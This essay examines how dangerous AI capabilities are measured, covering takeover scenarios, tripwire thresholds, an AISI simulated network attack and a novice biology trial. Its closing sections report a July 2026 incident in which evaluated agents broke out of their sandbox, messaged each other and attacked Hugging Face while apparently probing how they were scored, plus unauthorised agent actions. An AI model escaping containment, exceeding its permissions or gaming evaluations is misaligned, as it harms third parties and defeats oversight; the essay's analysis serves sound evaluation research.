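Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it has harmful aims of its own. Extreme harm here means something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a war between states. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need strong controls against misuse and separate tests of the model's propensities.

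The worst scenarios require several capabilities at once, and the user, another AI system or hired workers can supply some of them. An average score is therefore the wrong summary. A better one is the margin by which a route is open or closed:

margin = smallest value of (available level − required level), over all the capabilities the route needs

Suppose an attack requires exploiting software at level 70, planning at 50 and avoiding detection at 50. A model with levels of 90, 60 and 30 has a higher average than the attack requires, but it would be caught because it falls 20 short on avoiding detection, which makes its margin −20. If a criminal using the model can avoid detection at level 55, the margin becomes +5 and the attack is feasible. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the required levels for a real catastrophe.

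A list of dangerous capabilities also covers only the routes to harm that someone has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model may have abilities nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its results. A broad index may still rise as such an ability develops, even if nobody has noticed the ability itself.

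Tests for dangerous capabilities can create risks of their own. Someone could use a published set of questions about weapons to train a model for weapons work. A developer could also train a model to pass safety tests without making it safer, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

### From a list to takeover scenarios

Otto's website, TakeOverBench, combines these capabilities into four scenarios in which AI takes control. In the first, AI uses weapons of mass destruction, which requires seven capabilities, including cyber-offence, planning and self-proliferation. The second, takeover by persuasion, requires six. In the third, AI systems in powerful positions collude, using planning, situational awareness and political strategy. The fourth requires only AI development, presumably because a system that could keep improving itself would acquire the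 other capabilities.

The site tracks progress with existing benchmarks. The table gives the best scores listed in TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* in April 2026.

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score | Months since last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | 4 |
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
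| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |

The table has no benchmark for deception, and some of its benchmarks are only loosely related to the capabilities they stand in for. MakeMeSay tests whether a model can get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word, which is much easier than bringing about a change of government. ForecastBench tests predictions about future events, but predicting an election well doesn't require the ability to win one. Three of the scores were over a year old and came from models that developers had since replaced.

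Otto acknowledges that researchers don't know exactly which levels of capability are dangerous, and that they may not be able to measure them with benchmarks even if they did. For example, when the site replaced its eight-hour reference point for planning with METR's 40 hours, Claude Opus 4.5's planning score fell from 60% to 12%, so its apparent distance from danger more than doubled even though the model hadn't changed.

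TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* claims that such a takeover becomes possible once AI systems have the capabilities it lists. This may be true at some level of each capability, but the claim can't be tested unless that level is specified. The site's two sponsors also have a position in the debate. The Existential Risk Observatory works to inform the public about these risks, and PauseAI campaigns for a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems.

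A reader worried that careless developers would train their models to do well on TakeOverBench. Otto replied that companies have little commercial reason to make their models better at bioweapons, and that they already train for commercially valuable benchmarks, such as METR's. TakeOverBench also adds no new tests for them to train on.

### Self-sufficient AI and takeover-capable AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who made the brain-based forecasts, proposed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a "completely self-sufficient AI population" should replace AGI as the end point. Such a population could keep its machines running and keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings, and eventually it would need to develop new technology as resources ran short.

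Cotra chose this milestone because an AI system that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. It is also much harder to water down than "most cognitive tasks", and it is useful because it reveals a large disagreement. She thinks AI might reach it within five years, and more likely than not within ten, while many people who believe AGI already exists would consider that absurd.

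The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might have the skill to run every power station but lack the robots to do it, because people had never handed over the work. Cotra regards this as an advantage, since she expects companies to automate quickly once they can. A reader who expects unions, regulators or equipment shortages to delay automation by decades would disagree with her on an important point.

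Self-sufficiency could be a late warning, though. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take control while still depending on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them. So she argues against waiting for self-sufficiency before adopting safeguards, and suggests watching for smaller steps towards it.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a milestone more directly tied to the danger, "takeover-capable AI". Roughly, this is AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it tried and nobody else had powerful AI. Indirect routes count, such as escaping and building a stronger system that then takes over, or helping a government seize power.

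A reader objected that too much depends on the condition that nobody else has powerful AI. If only one country could develop AI for the foreseeable future, it might have a 25% chance of dominating the world even if it started with today's systems, so today's AI might already count as takeover-capable. The reader suggested asking about specific events instead. For example, stealing a model would count as catastrophic if it at least doubled the chance of an AI-assisted takeover, compared with a world where the theft never happened but later security was equally good.

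Greenblatt agreed that his notion was problematic but thought the alternatives were harder to reason about. Another version from the same discussion sets the line where AI is so capable that plausible interventions over a few months could no longer prevent a takeover. This is the most useful version for a government, which needs to know how long it can wait. But testing the AI alone isn't enough to measure it, because it also depends on how quickly companies and governments could respond.

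### Tripwires and the hardest practical tests

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky looks for thresholds that would apply well before a takeover. A tripwire is a capability that triggers a developer's commitment to take specific precautions, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. He looks for capabilities that might emerge fairly soon, would be hard to protect against, and carry either a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Ordinary fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents.

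He pairs each tripwire with a "limit evaluation", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within about a year.

| Tripwire | Possible limit evaluation |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the standard of top experts | People with some training attempt harmless tasks that normally require top experts |
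| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the standard of the best intelligence services | Professionals use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Finding or exploiting serious software flaws at a dramatically faster rate | Security researchers use the model, and evaluators measure how many more flaws they find |
| Making professional persuasion far cheaper | Volunteers see either an AI campaign or a traditional one, and evaluators compare the cost per changed vote |
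| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | The model does tasks from researchers' real work, and evaluators look for faster progress |

Tests of dangerous capabilities have a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to find out how easily the ability to design one could spread.

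Cheaper tests can still make expensive ones unnecessary, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a task probably can't guide someone through it. Passing a cheaper test proves little. Even a model that passed the limit evaluation might not increase real risk, because a controlled test differs from real conditions. Karnofsky argues that after such a pass, developers should assume a strong possibility that the capability exists, since they would have no practical way left to rule it out. That seems right, although it means some expensive precautions will prove unnecessary.

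Karnofsky presents his tripwires as a starting point, without detailed estimates of the damage. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come close to a limit evaluation for cyber-attacks. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

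AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a difference at least this large between the two versions would occur by chance more than a third of the time even if they were equally good. But the newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it, so the improvement is probably real.

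Under LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a 30% success rate over 32 steps would imply about 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% success rate about 98.4%. An evaluator who tested each step separately might hardly notice the difference, which is a good reason to test the whole sequence.

The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. AISI instructed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have triggered an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once it has access to them, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI is now adding active defences to its tests.

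Another feature of the test may understate the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, and a rich attacker could pay for more tokens.

According to Epoch AI, sceptics point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, without causing a cyber catastrophe. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The absence of a catastrophe is good evidence that such skills don't immediately lead to disaster, but weaker evidence that they are harmless. The outcome also depends on the released product's safeguards, who has tried to misuse it and how well defenders have prepared, any of which could change while the model stays the same.

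### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The main worry about biological weapons is that a model could guide an untrained person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting experiments. But those tests don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice can get the right advice out of a model and apply it over a long task.

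The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from AI models from mid-2025. About four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show that AI makes no difference. A rough 95% range for the success rate with AI runs from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. But the trial counts against the idea that access to a model that outscores experts on written tests turns most novices into competent laboratory workers. If the AI had raised the success rate to 50%, 153 people would have been more than enough to detect the increase.

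This trial is much closer to Karnofsky's limit evaluation than a multiple-choice test is, because it measures what people achieve and includes a comparison group. His tripwire requires a substantial chance of success, and the success rate of about 5% suggests that these models were well below it for the people in the trial. Someone with more training, more time or a more recent model might do better.

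In the cyber test, the model carried out the attack itself, and the main uncertainty is how it would perform against defenders. In the biology trial, people had to do the physical work themselves, using the model's advice, and most failed. A high score on a written virology test is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a completed attack on a simulated network, even if the percentage scores on the two tests are the same.

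### Thresholds that companies and governments use

OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity is a tripwire of the kind Karnofsky describes. The level concerns attacks on well-protected systems. AISI's test network has no active defenders, so completing it would not show whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI had to use its own judgement about Astra, and an outsider would need access to the unrestricted model to check that judgement.

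Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained twofold acceleration of progress. METR's estimate for the company is right at twofold, with a range that extends well above and below it. Whether a company has reached the threshold can also depend on whether it counts acceleration that AI didn't cause. If the pace doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, which is below the threshold. The word "sustained" is open to argument too, because a year of fast progress can look temporary until another year has passed.

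The European Union's AI Act uses training computation as a stand-in for general capability. If a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and imposes extra safety duties. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold for the same duties. The threshold is ten times Cotra's estimate of the computation a human brain performs during childhood and early adulthood, though the law doesn't rely on that comparison.

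Training computation is easy to calculate, and a model that deliberately does badly on tests can't hide it. A developer also knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, so the threshold gives earlier warning than any test of the finished model. But the threshold does not measure particular abilities. AISI's results changed between two versions of the same model, and they improved when a model could use more tokens during an attack, which the training figure does not count. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor measure of whether they are dangerous.

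### What happened in July 2026

Evaluators now have evidence from real incidents as well as tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation took part. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

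The July attack fell far short of a catastrophe as Shevlane and colleagues define one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that four steps each need separate evidence: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any chance to recover. The attack provides evidence about the initial failure and some about its spread, but people intervened and Hugging Face recovered.

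In 122 runs, AISI also recorded agents taking 19 actions that nobody had authorised. If each occurred in a different run, that is about 16% of runs, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Such behaviour is therefore not confined to one company's badly configured test, though the count does not measure how serious the actions were.

These figures can't be combined into a single rate of misbehaviour. About 58% of the agents in the OpenAI evaluation joined the attack, but they could read each other's messages, so they did not make 1,200 independent decisions. The tests also differ in how often they give an agent a reason or an opportunity to break the rules.

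### Whether a general score would have given warning

A general index could have shown in advance that models were becoming more capable, and perhaps that serious cyber skills were likely to arrive sometime in 2026. It couldn't have pointed specifically to July, because the leading models were close to the general trend that spring. Tests of specific capabilities gave better warning, because by May AISI had reported that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model could each take over a small undefended network. It was therefore publicly known about two months before the attack that models had the necessary skill.

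Even the cyber tests covered only part of what happened, because AISI measured separate attempts by a model, while OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate. If each agent had a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, at least one of 1,200 independent agents would probably succeed. If it could tell the others, hundreds might follow, although only one or two would have found the way by themselves. The model's general intelligence score would be the same whether the company ran one copy or a thousand.

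Access mattered too, because the same agents, however skilled, could not have reached Hugging Face from an environment with no working connection to the outside. LeCun is right to blame the sandboxes. But developers give agents tools and network access to make them more useful, and better containment limits that usefulness. A test with weak containment can turn into an incident.

The agents also had time because OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only days later. They could continue after mistakes that a watchful defender might have used to stop them. They persisted partly because of their own capabilities and partly because the company's monitoring was slow. A measure of how long a model can work on a task would capture only the effect of the capabilities.

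Propensity is the hardest part to infer from a score. AISI told the models it tested to attack, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk and found no simple relation between ability and safety. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 trained for longer reasoning was less safe on several measures than the ordinary version, while some newer Gemini models were safer than older ones. The safety ranking also changed when the researchers tried to trick the models into breaking their rules. Llama models that had looked safe under direct questioning became much easier to misuse, while Claude models mostly resisted these attempts.

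A test might have predicted the July attack if it had put many copies of the model in an environment with a hidden way out, given them a goal that was easier to reach by cheating, and recorded how many escaped. It would have needed a second, secure enclosure around the first, because a model that escaped would otherwise have carried out the attack.
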